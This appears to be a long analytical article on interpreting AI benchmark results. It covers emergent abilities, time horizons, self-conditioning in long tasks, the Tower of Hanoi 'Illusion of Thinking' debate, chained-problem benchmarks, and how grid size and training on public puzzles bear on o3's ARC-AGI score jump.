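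Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving partial credit for 37 doesn't help them. This is a fair reason to care about jumps, but it doesn't settle whether anything changed abruptly inside the models. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, accepts both sides. An athlete's jump height improves gradually with training, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Much real reasoning resembles the hurdle, because one wrong step can ruin the result. Until someone has solved a task, it may be unclear which steps to track, so smooth underlying progress doesn't necessarily help with forecasting.

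Some abrupt changes remain under smoother scoring. In Wei's example, transcribing words into a phonetic alphabet, even the probability that models assign to the right answer has a sharp bend. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their results on 12 datasets with their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Performance improved from the start on eight datasets. On the other four (two multiple-choice exams and two sets of mathematics problems), models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

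For the exams, the turning point remained when Du and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong marks with the probability of the correct option or with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities. The Brier score improved earlier, but only to the level of a model that gives all four options equal probability. A smooth early improvement in the Brier score can therefore come from better-calibrated guessing. This weakens another of Schaeffer and colleagues' results, that jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score. The exam answers are single letters, so their length cannot explain the turning point. However, scores climbed gradually after that point, so it was a change in slope rather than a jump.

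Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that jumps can also come from luck in training. They trained hundreds of small models of different sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not. The clusters remained when the researchers scored each model by its loss on its worst token, a continuous measure. As size increased, the share of successful models mostly rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched suddenly from failure to success. A laboratory that trains one model of each size could therefore see a real jump in ability even though the chance of success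 had changed only slightly.

These replies show that Schaeffer and colleagues did not explain every jump, but their explanation still holds for long arithmetic, where the same outputs improve smoothly under a different score. A sharp rise on long, all-or-nothing items is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model until someone has checked partial credit and shorter items. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends similar checks before claiming emergence, and warns that averaging easy and hard items together can by itself create an apparent threshold.

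### Does progress have units?

The gains in the even mix are steady only if each doubling of the horizon counts as an equal amount of progress. Suppose instead that the items are spread evenly by number of steps, from 1 to 100,000, so that nine in ten are longer than 10,000 steps. The six models would then score about 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.7%, 1.4%, 2.9% and 5.8%. These scores rise exponentially, while scores on the even mix rise in a nearly straight line, even though both tests are evenly spread in some sense.

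Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026), argues that every measure of AI has this problem. We can call a jump large only if the units represent the same amount everywhere on the scale, as degrees of temperature do. Test scores mostly just rank people. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better. Ratings based on wins and losses do have consistent units, but those units measure the chance of winning.

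Epoch AI's index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored only slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol, uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). This method places models and benchmarks on one scale, and sets the units by assuming that scores follow the same S-shaped curve on every benchmark, apart from shifting and stretching. On a typical benchmark, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability, and going from 27% to 88% counts as three. Lewis notes that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the data about as well and would give different intervals, though he concedes that it would change the overall trend little. The more serious worry is that the curves may differ in shape between benchmarks, in which case the data determine only the order of the models.

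Time horizons are measured in minutes, but Lewis denies that a minute is a unit of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If equal numbers of minutes were equal amounts of capability, that update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the increase was 1.3 doublings.

Lewis also suspects that changes in the mix of tests exaggerated an acceleration in 2024, which appears in both Epoch's index and METR's horizons. About a quarter of METR's tasks are very short software actions, and progress sped up around when models moved beyond them. Lewis suggests that longer tasks separate models more sharply because many actions in a row must succeed. But under the half-life formula, a steady doubling of the horizon gives equally steep curves for short and long tasks, so something else, such as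 occasional failures unrelated to length, would have to flatten the curve for the short ones. Lewis calls the evidence for the wider explanation "far from conclusive".

The best answer to Lewis is to measure something that already has units instead of looking for units of capability. Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier post that makes much the same complaint about ordinary benchmarks, makes an exception for time horizons, the profits that agents earn and the working time that AI saves. If a model's time horizon doubled, the tasks it can complete have changed, and this can be true whatever "capability" means. The models are the same in every column of the table, so the differences between the columns come from the tests, even if capability has no equal units.

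Lewis agrees that economic measures are the least bad, but objects that horizons translate only loosely into economic value. While horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of programmers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speedup, with many caveats about the speedup. Economic measures also have problems as a guide to the future. One reader pointed out that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at the same pace, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

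A large jump can still have a definite meaning for a stated mix of task lengths. When the horizon grows from 500 to 1,000 steps, someone whose tasks all take 1,000 steps gets twice as many of them done, while someone whose tasks all take 10 steps gains less than one success per hundred tasks.

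## Experiments that make a task longer and keep each step the same

Experimenters can separate length from most other causes of difficulty by choosing one simple operation and increasing the number of times it must be done. In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues, who derived the horizon formula, built such a task to measure execution, which means carrying out a known plan. In their example of an agent that books flights, planning is deciding to compare the times, baggage rules and reviews of every flight, and execution is looking them all up and combining them correctly.

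### A running sum

The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn (one message to the model and its reply), the experimenter names a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The dictionary provides all the knowledge the task requires and the sequence of words provides the plan, so the model only has to work out the sums. The experimenter can lengthen the task by adding turns or by naming several words per turn.

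Sinha and colleagues first gave the models one word per turn and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning. They ran seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, 100 times each. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with constant accuracy per step would do that badly only if that accuracy were about 95.5% or lower.

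Larger models lasted for more turns than smaller ones from the same family. The gains showed no sign of shrinking, although three or four sizes per family are too few to establish a trend.

The models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only looked up numbers, or only added pairs of numbers without keeping a total. Their accuracy declined slowly when they kept a running total of numbers that the experimenter supplied directly, and much faster when they also had to look up each number.

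### Self-conditioning

Accuracy on individual steps also fell as a run went on. Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if the model adds the right number to its own previous total, even when that total is wrong, so mistakes carried over from earlier steps can't explain the drop. They suggested that a long record might confuse a model whatever it contains, or that a model might make more errors after seeing its own earlier ones, which they call self-conditioning.

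The researchers replaced the model's past answers in the conversation record with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With no errors in the record, the models were still less accurate than on turn 1, so length alone did some harm. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell further, although the record stayed the same length. Making the models bigger reduced only the harm from length. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after 100 error-free turns, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose.

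A likely explanation is that language models learn to predict how a text continues, and a text full of wrong sums probably continues with another wrong sum. The same tendency helps when a prompt contains correct worked examples. The artificial errors may not resemble the ones a model makes on its own, so the size of the effect in normal use is less certain than its existence.

Self-conditioning can begin only after the first mistake, so it does not explain the short horizons. Qwen3-32B's poor result must come from ordinary mistakes and the growing record. Self-conditioning matters when a task continues after an error, as most real work does. It makes a second error more likely when the agent should be repairing the first, so its effect resembles a lower repair rate r in the formula with repair.

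There is some evidence of this in real agents. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that the agent kept building on an earlier mistake in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores. These shares are best read as upper limits, because an agent can also repeat itself when it fails to find a better action.

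Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not self-condition. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. These models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers rather than plausible continuations. The software also deletes their earlier reasoning between turns, so each turn depends less on the ones before it.

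Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not have this effect, and they still got worse when the record contained faulty worked steps. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped a Gemma 3 model, but this works only because the running sum depends on nothing except the latest total. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers helped Gemma 3 in the early turns, but the checking then filled up the context window. It did almost nothing for the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. The researchers did not try the altered records on any other family of reasoning models, so it is still a guess that other developers' reasoning models are equally immune.

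### Thousands of steps in one reply

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tried handled more than six, including Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Reasoning models handled many more, though the number varied widely between them.

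The second column of this table gives the measured limits for four of them. The other columns show what these limits would imply if step accuracy were constant.

| Model | Longest sum at 80% | Steps per error | Score on 10-step items | Score on 1,000-step items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 9,750 | 99.9% | 90% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | about 1,900 | 99.5% | 60% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1,700 | 99.4% | 56% |
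| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 540 | 98.2% | 16% |

The four models would score within two points of one another on a benchmark of 100 ten-step sums, so chance could easily change their order. Their scores on thousand-step sums would differ enough to make the best model obvious.

The measured limits are rough, because cost restricted the researchers to 20 to 50 runs per model. They also come from one artificial task, adding up a list of numbers, and GPT-5's fivefold lead may not hold on other tasks. In principle a network can learn to add many numbers in parallel, so a future model could improve on this task without getting better at long sequences. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of two-by-two matrix multiplications, which computer scientists believe are harder to do in parallel. The pattern was similar. Models couldn't multiply even two matrices without written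 reasoning, and they managed considerably more with it.

The running-sum test gives no credit for self-correction either. A model that corrects a wrong total three turns later still fails, although in many real tasks it would have succeeded.

Even in this task, the number of steps does not fully determine the difficulty. With the total number of steps fixed, Qwen3-32B did worse when they were split into many short turns than into fewer long ones. Gemma 3 12B did best with either the shortest or the longest turns and badly in between. Two tests of the same total length could therefore rank these models differently.

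### The Illusion of Thinking

Three months earlier, a team at Apple had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from a similar experiment. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave language models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules.

The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and n disks of different sizes. At the start, all the disks are on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The largest disk can't reach its new peg until the other n − 1 disks are on the spare peg, and getting them there takes as many moves as a whole puzzle with n − 1 disks. Then the largest disk moves once, and the others need the same number of moves again to end up on top of it. If M(n) is the minimum number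 of moves for n disks,

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks needs at least M(n) = 2^n − 1 moves. One disk needs 1 move, five disks need 31, and ten disks need 1,023.

Solutions to the other puzzles lengthen more slowly as the puzzles get bigger. In Checker Jumping, two rows of n checkers swap places across a single gap, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The researchers analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens for each answer.

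Accuracy fell to about zero on every puzzle once the puzzle was large enough. On the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves. On Checker Jumping they collapsed at 24 moves, and on River Crossing at 11. The reasoning versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek beat the ordinary versions on medium-sized puzzles but had no advantage on the smallest, and both versions failed on the largest. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning versions also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles grew, although they had plenty of tokens left.

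Shojaee and colleagues also put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The team concluded that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Some of this collapse is simple arithmetic. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so under all-or-nothing scoring it roughly squares the chance of success. The next table shows this for two models with constant step accuracy.

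| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

On a chart of success rate against number of disks, the model with 99% accuracy per move appears to suddenly lose the ability to solve the puzzle between six and nine disks, even though its accuracy per move stays the same.

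But a constant error rate can't explain the whole result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect on five disks. If that means 24 correct answers out of 25, the same accuracy per move would give it about a 71% chance of solving eight disks. Its accuracy on eight disks collapsed instead, so its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

The positions of the errors suggest the same. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves on the ten-disk puzzle but went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks. The opening moves were apparently harder in the larger puzzle, contrary to the assumption behind Zhao's estimates of risk within a task. This may be because the model has to track more disks, in which case the steps aren't perfectly identical.

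### What the replies leave standing

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a quick reply to the paper written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the design of the experiment. Some of its objections were plainly right. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the original study marked models as failing when they didn't solve impossible puzzles. The largest Towers of Hanoi puzzles were also impossible in practice. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens, but 13 disks need 82,000, which is over the limit.

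Apple's revised paper drops River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The main result changes little, because the models had already failed at three pairs and eight disks.

Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the token limit, and argues that models cut their answers short. One output read, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early would also explain why models reasoned less on large puzzles, but it doesn't explain illegal moves. A model that only stopped early would leave a short list with no mistakes, but on the eight-disk puzzle, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

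Randomness in how models pick each token was not the main cause either. When Shojaee and colleagues turned it off for DeepSeek-R1, the model collapsed at eight disks, a size at which it had solved 18% of puzzles with randomness on.

In one experiment, Lawsen asked models to write a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, instead of listing the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but the result is believable because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise.

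Shojaee and colleagues reply that asking for a program tests the wrong thing, just as allowing a calculator would defeat the purpose of an exam in working out integrals by hand. This is a reasonable defence of their test, but the program still shows that the models had a method for solving the puzzle. A program for 15 disks is also no longer than one for three, so asking for a program removes the extra length.

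Sinha and colleagues interpret the collapse as a failure of execution. The models follow the correct procedure for many moves at first, so they evidently know it, and a longer task gives them more chances to make a mistake. Apple's own test supports this interpretation for the Tower of Hanoi, because the models did not improve when the prompt included the algorithm, as they should have if they had lacked a plan.

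Their account fits the other puzzles less well. In River Crossing with three pairs, the first wrong move came as early as move 4 of 11, which is too early for length to be the cause. Each crossing requires choosing among several groups of passengers, whereas every move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, so the models may have had little to learn from. In either case, what the models lack is more like planning than execution.

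The algorithm Apple supplied for Checker Jumping doesn't settle the matter, because a model that follows it still has to search for the solution by trying every possible move and going back when one fails. The two research teams agree that models fail to carry out long procedures reliably, and differ mainly over whether to call this a failure of reasoning. For interpreting benchmark scores, it is more useful to distinguish between the puzzles. A slightly lower error rate would have moved the point of collapse on the Tower of Hanoi by a disk or two, but would probably have changed nothing on River Crossing.

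### Chains of existing problems

Other researchers make long tasks by joining ordinary problems of known difficulty. *R-Horizon* (2025) does this with competition mathematics, replacing a number in one problem with a formula that uses the answer to the previous problem. In one chain, the first problem is about a game with tokens, and its answer minus 805 is the length in hours of a morning walk in the next problem. The formula gives the original number if the earlier answer is right, so each problem keeps its usual solution and difficulty. The model must get every answer in the chain right.

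If errors were independent, the success rate on a chain would be the product of the success rates on its problems. The table compares the actual results with this prediction, calculated here from each model's average on single problems. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and MATH500 is a set of easier problems.

| Model and test | Single problems | Problems in chain | Predicted | Actual |
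|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 16 | 35% | 0% |

Most of these results are far below the prediction, but Qwen3's on the 2024 competition is close to it. Models may have memorized some of the 2024 problems, which had been online for longer, and this would let them answer without working through the whole chain. *R-Horizon* found cases where a model got the last answer right after getting an earlier one wrong. That should be nearly impossible, and the paper suggests the model may have seen the problem in training.

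The small R1-Qwen-7B model did worse than predicted when given several unrelated problems at once, and much worse still when the problems depended on one another. Most of its errors were mistakes within a problem, and few came from the formulas linking the problems. Sometimes the model stopped before the end.

The models also divided their tokens poorly among the problems. Even DeepSeek-R1 wrote at length about the first problems and less about the later ones. When models went back to check their work, they usually checked the current problem, and in more than half the cases they never returned to an earlier one.

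R1-Qwen-7B scored 50.6% on eight-problem chains after training on chains of four problems, compared with 8.4% after the same training on single problems. On single MATH500 problems, the chain-trained model scored 94.6% and the other 95.6%. A benchmark made up only of short items would have ranked the chain-trained model slightly lower and not shown its sixfold improvement on long ones. Some of that improvement came from learning to spend fewer tokens on each problem, which is a real gain but has little to do with being better at mathematics.

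Accuracy doesn't always decline gradually as chains get longer. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of mostly small and older models, GPT-4o Mini solved every algebra chain of up to four steps and none with five. The paper attributes this to errors multiplying, but that can't explain so sudden a drop, because a model that never fails at four steps should nearly always succeed at five. More likely, the model ran out of some resource or changed its method at that length.

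The same study shows that a longer task doesn't always require more steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku was always right when adding as many as 300 identical terms, because it multiplied instead. The longest version had 295 more addition steps than the shortest, but multiplication made them unnecessary.

### Where newer models stand

Chained tests were still hard for the leading models in early 2026. *LongCoT* has 2,500 problems in mathematics, chemistry, computer science, chess and logic. Leading models can manage each step separately, but a whole problem takes tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. When the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 scored 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.1%.

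Models can score this low even when each step is quite reliable. If a typical problem had 100 equally hard steps, a score of 10% would mean a step accuracy of 97.7%, and raising that accuracy to 98.8% would triple the score. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.2. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 games can run past 700 frames, which suggests that the limit on task length is now much higher.

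In *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim tested eight reasoning models from five leading families on logic problems with up to 22 levels of deduction. All eight fell to the level of guessing as the depth increased. The hardest problems also came with 62,000 tokens of text, so the amount of reading may have contributed to the decline. All the models can accept texts that long, but evidently that doesn't guarantee they can reason about them.

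## Grid size and o3's jump on the ARC puzzles

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the oldest ARC benchmark, vary widely in size. Comparing results on small and large puzzles can therefore help show whether size contributed to o3's sudden jump in scores, which many people took for a breakthrough in reasoning.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, most often three, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a small puzzle with three-by-three grids, in which each input row has one grey cell. The grey cell's position determines the colour of the whole row in the output.

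A grid can be any rectangle from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, with up to ten colours. The solver gets two guesses and no partial credit, so one guess must have the right dimensions and the right colour in every cell, which means 900 correct cells on the largest grids.

Chollet made 1,000 puzzles by hand. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), 400 are public training puzzles, 400 are public evaluation puzzles, and 100 are private puzzles for competitions. The other 100 are "semi-private" puzzles for testing commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, so testing them requires sending the puzzles there.

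### From 5% to 87.5%

GPT-3 scored 0% on the ARC puzzles in 2020, and four years later GPT-4o had reached only 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported somewhat higher scores for the first reasoning models. Three months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported results for a preview of OpenAI's o3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that the version OpenAI released scored much lower than the preview.

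| Model | Results published | Score on semi-private puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 5% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 9.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | September 2024 | 14% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 18% |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% |
| Released o3, low effort | April 2025 | 41% |
| Released o3, medium effort | April 2025 | 53% |

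The o3 preview made either 6 or 1,024 independent attempts, called samples, at each puzzle and submitted the most common answer. Each sample used about 56,000 tokens on average in both set-ups. At the prices ARC Prize later adopted, each puzzle cost about $27 with 6 samples and $4,560 with 1,024. ARC Prize called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

Other systems had scored far above 5%. Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, notes in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) that the best entry in that year's competition reached about 55% on the private puzzles. A combination of many low-compute entries reached 81%. But people had built those systems specifically for ARC, whereas o3 was a general model that also did well in mathematics and programming.

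### Sorting the puzzles by size

Mikel Bober-Irizar, an AI researcher who had studied language models on ARC before, offered a different explanation within days. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (2024), Bober-Irizar analyzed the 400 public evaluation puzzles, 366 of which the o3 preview had solved. Bober-Irizar measured each puzzle's size by the number of cells (or "pixels") in its example grids, then compared how often each model solved puzzles of each size.

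Models were already good at the smallest puzzles before o3. Each new model could handle larger ones, but all the earlier models struggled above about 512 cells. o3 still did well up to perhaps 4,096. For a puzzle with three pairs of equal square grids, 512 cells means grids of about 9×9, and 4,096 means grids of about 26×26. These limits are rough readings of a chart. A puzzle's cell count also grows with its number of examples, and more examples might make the rule easier to find, but Bober-Irizar found the same pattern when measuring the size of each example instead.

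Most of the puzzles have close to 1,024 cells, or about 13×13 per grid in the same case. A model limited to 512 cells therefore fails most of the benchmark, while one limited to 4,096 can attempt nearly all of it. Bober-Irizar concluded that this threshold effect might exaggerate o3's gain, and that earlier models might reason better than their scores suggested.

The half-life formula gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose every puzzle had 1,024 cells and only size mattered. GPT-4o's score of 5% would then correspond to a 50% horizon of about 240 cells, and o3's 75.7% to one of about 2,550. The 70-point rise would require about three and a half doublings of the horizon. The real puzzles vary in size and in many other ways, so this only shows that a jump that large is possible without any sudden change in the model.

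### People and large grids

Larger puzzles might also have harder rules, so o3 could have solved more of them just because it reasoned better. To check this, Bober-Irizar used people's success rates as a measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

The human results come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which tested 1,729 online workers on the 800 public puzzles. About 10 to 12 people tried each puzzle, with three attempts each. On average, they solved 76.2% of the training puzzles and 64.2% of the evaluation puzzles. In Bober-Irizar's comparison, people did about equally well on small and large puzzles. The o3 preview beat the average person on small puzzles but did worse on the largest ones.

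LeGris and colleagues had already compared people's success with the size of the output grid. On the evaluation puzzles, which Bober-Irizar analysed, the correlation was −0.02, practically zero. On the training puzzles it was −0.16, a weak tendency for people to fail more often on larger grids, with size accounting for less than 3% of the variation between puzzles. So "no dependence on size" is accurate for the evaluation set but slightly too strong for the benchmark as a whole.

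The comparison between people and language models is uneven because people had help with large grids. They saw coloured pictures, and their drawing tool let them copy the whole test input, paste parts of it and fill an area with one click. A person who has found the rule may need only a few clicks to complete a grid of 900 cells, while a language model has to write every cell. The human results are good evidence that larger puzzles don't have harder rules, but they don't show that large grids would be easy for a person who had to read and write them as text.

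### A grid as a line of text

OpenAI gave o3 each grid as rows of digits, one digit per colour. A language model reads these rows one after another, so neighbouring cells in a row stay close together, but neighbouring cells in a column can be far apart. In a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it can be about 60 tokens apart, because each cell uses a digit and a separator. To recognise a tall shape, the model has to connect digits across many rows. People would find this hard too. *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024) warns against underestimating how difficult it is to find symmetries from text alone.

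The answer is long as well. A 30×30 output takes up to 1,800 tokens, and one missing digit can push the rest of a row out of line. A model that has found the rule and gets each token right 99.9% of the time would succeed on 98% of 3×3 outputs, 63% of outputs of average size for the evaluation set (235 cells) and 17% of the largest. This calculation probably exaggerates the decline, since a row of identical background cells is easy to copy. But Bober-Irizar found several puzzles on which o3's answer clearly followed the right idea but skipped a row or had the wrong grid size.

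Other researchers have treated length as an obstacle on ARC. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) describes an ARC solver whose builders wanted as few tokens per puzzle as possible because models get slower and less accurate on long inputs. They cut the model's vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64 and left out separators between digits. *DiARC* (2026) gives answer length as one reason models struggle to get every step right.

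Reading direction also matters. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024), an earlier paper by Bober-Irizar, let models such as GPT-4 try puzzles both row by row and column by column. This raised their scores by up to 100%, because rules about columns became easier when each column's cells were next to each other. Some of the improvement probably came from extra guesses, since models got three with the altered versions and one without them. Bober-Irizar expected models that reason in writing to benefit less.

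### The enlargement test

Bober-Irizar then changed the size of puzzles directly by duplicating every row and column. This turns each cell into a two-by-two block, so the picture looks the same but has four times as many cells. If a model can solve the original but fails on the enlarged version, the rule is unlikely to be the cause.

Bober-Irizar used o1-mini, having no access to o3 and finding o1 too expensive. ARC Prize had recorded o1-mini solving 57 public puzzles. Bober-Irizar ran these again, kept the 39 that o1-mini solved on the first try, and enlarged them. The model solved only 8 of the enlarged versions.

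Choosing puzzles that a model has just solved makes any later result look worse, because some of the successes were lucky. A fair comparison would have run the 39 original puzzles once more. In the first re-run, o1-mini repeated its success on 39 of 57 puzzles, or 68%, and it should repeat its success on those 39 at least as often. It would probably have solved 27 or more of them. Even from 27, a drop to 8 is far more than luck is likely to explain.

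The drop is close to what independent errors in each cell would produce. With four times as many cells, the expected success rate is 68% to the fourth power, or 22%, which is eight or nine of the 39 puzzles. If o1-mini solved more than 68% of the originals, its accuracy per cell must have fallen on the enlarged puzzles, because it solved fewer of them than this formula predicts.

Enlarging a puzzle changes more than its size. A line one cell thick becomes two cells thick, and the model has to detect that the new puzzle is made of blocks. It could then shrink the grids, solve the original puzzle and enlarge the answer, so failure on the enlarged version may partly come from missing this shortcut. Nobody tested people on the enlarged puzzles, although people would presumably find them about as easy as the originals.

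The test also can't show where o1-mini went wrong. Bober-Irizar acknowledges that the model might have failed to understand the large grids or to write out the right answer. The title gives perception as the cause, but failing to write out a long answer would be a failure of execution. Later experiments have tried to separate perception from reasoning.

### Large grids and practice

A later experiment found a similar drop in much smaller models, and suggests that practice can remove some of it. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (October 2026), Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues used programs that generate many versions of an ARC puzzle with the same kind of rule. They trained three small models on either small grids (up to 15×15) or large ones (over 16×16), then tested them on new examples of both sizes. The table shows how many puzzles the models solved.

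| Model | Trained small, tested small | Trained small, tested large | Trained large, tested large | Trained large, tested small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 24.3% | 65% | 51.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53.1% | 12.7% | 42.4% | 36.4% |
| T5Gemma | 64.4% | 5.9% | 33.9% | 45% |

All three models did badly on large grids after training on small ones, even though the rules were of the same kind. But Qwen3 did almost as well when trained and tested on large grids as when trained and tested on small ones, so most of its difficulty came from the unfamiliar size. T5Gemma still solved far fewer large puzzles than small ones when it had trained on grids of the same size, possibly in part because its context window is shorter than Qwen3's.

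These models have only a few billion active parameters and were trained on the same families of rules, so the figures provide little direct evidence about o3. But they fit Bober-Irizar's claim that a model can handle a rule at one grid size and fail at another.

Simple tasks outside ARC show a similar decline. In *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025), Claude 3.7 without extended reasoning found three-letter words in 95% of the smallest letter grids and 2% of the largest. This is weaker evidence about the effect of length alone, because the largest grids (up to 100×100) were much bigger than any in ARC, and a larger grid has more places to search, which makes the task harder for people too.

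### Training on ARC puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 puzzles. Some people saw this as the real reason for the score, and *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, a post on LessWrong, makes that accusation. It goes too far if it means that o3 had seen the answers, because the semi-private puzzles were not in the set OpenAI used. But as Mitchell points out, Chollet designed ARC for solvers that need little or no practice on such puzzles. The training also made the preview's score hard to compare with those of models that had not practised in the same way.

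OpenAI said it had not directly trained the released version of o3 on ARC, though its training data probably included some of the puzzles from the internet. This version scored 53% at medium effort, 23 points below the preview with six samples. That gap can't all be attributed to training on ARC, because the released version was a different model, had less computing power for each puzzle and was trained further for use in chat and other products. But 53% is still nearly three times o1-preview's 18%, so direct training on ARC is unlikely to explain the whole jump.

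More recent models also do better on familiar puzzles. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested eight open reasoning models on ARC-style puzzles public since 2023 and on 1,600 new ones built around the same concepts. The models averaged 54% on the old puzzles and 31% on the new ones. Some models may have seen the old puzzles in training, but the new ones may also be harder, for instance because they display the results of counting in a more complicated way.

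The training and grid-size explanations for o3's jump overlap. The training puzzles include large grids, so practising on them could have taught o3 to keep rows and columns aligned, as well as what kinds of rule to expect. In Nishat and colleagues' experiment, training on large grids greatly improved results on new large grids. If training did the same for o3, both explanations would be partly right.

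### Many attempts

Sampling many answers and choosing the most common one can hide a model's occasional mistakes. If the mistakes are random slips, the wrong grids will mostly differ from one another while the correct grids are all the same, so the correct grid can win the vote even if most attempts fail. For example, suppose a model solves a puzzle on 10% of its attempts and never makes the same mistake twice. The correct grid has only an 11% chance of appearing at least twice in 6 samples, but it should appear about 100 times in 1,024. Voting doesn't help if the model applies the same wrong rule in most attempts.

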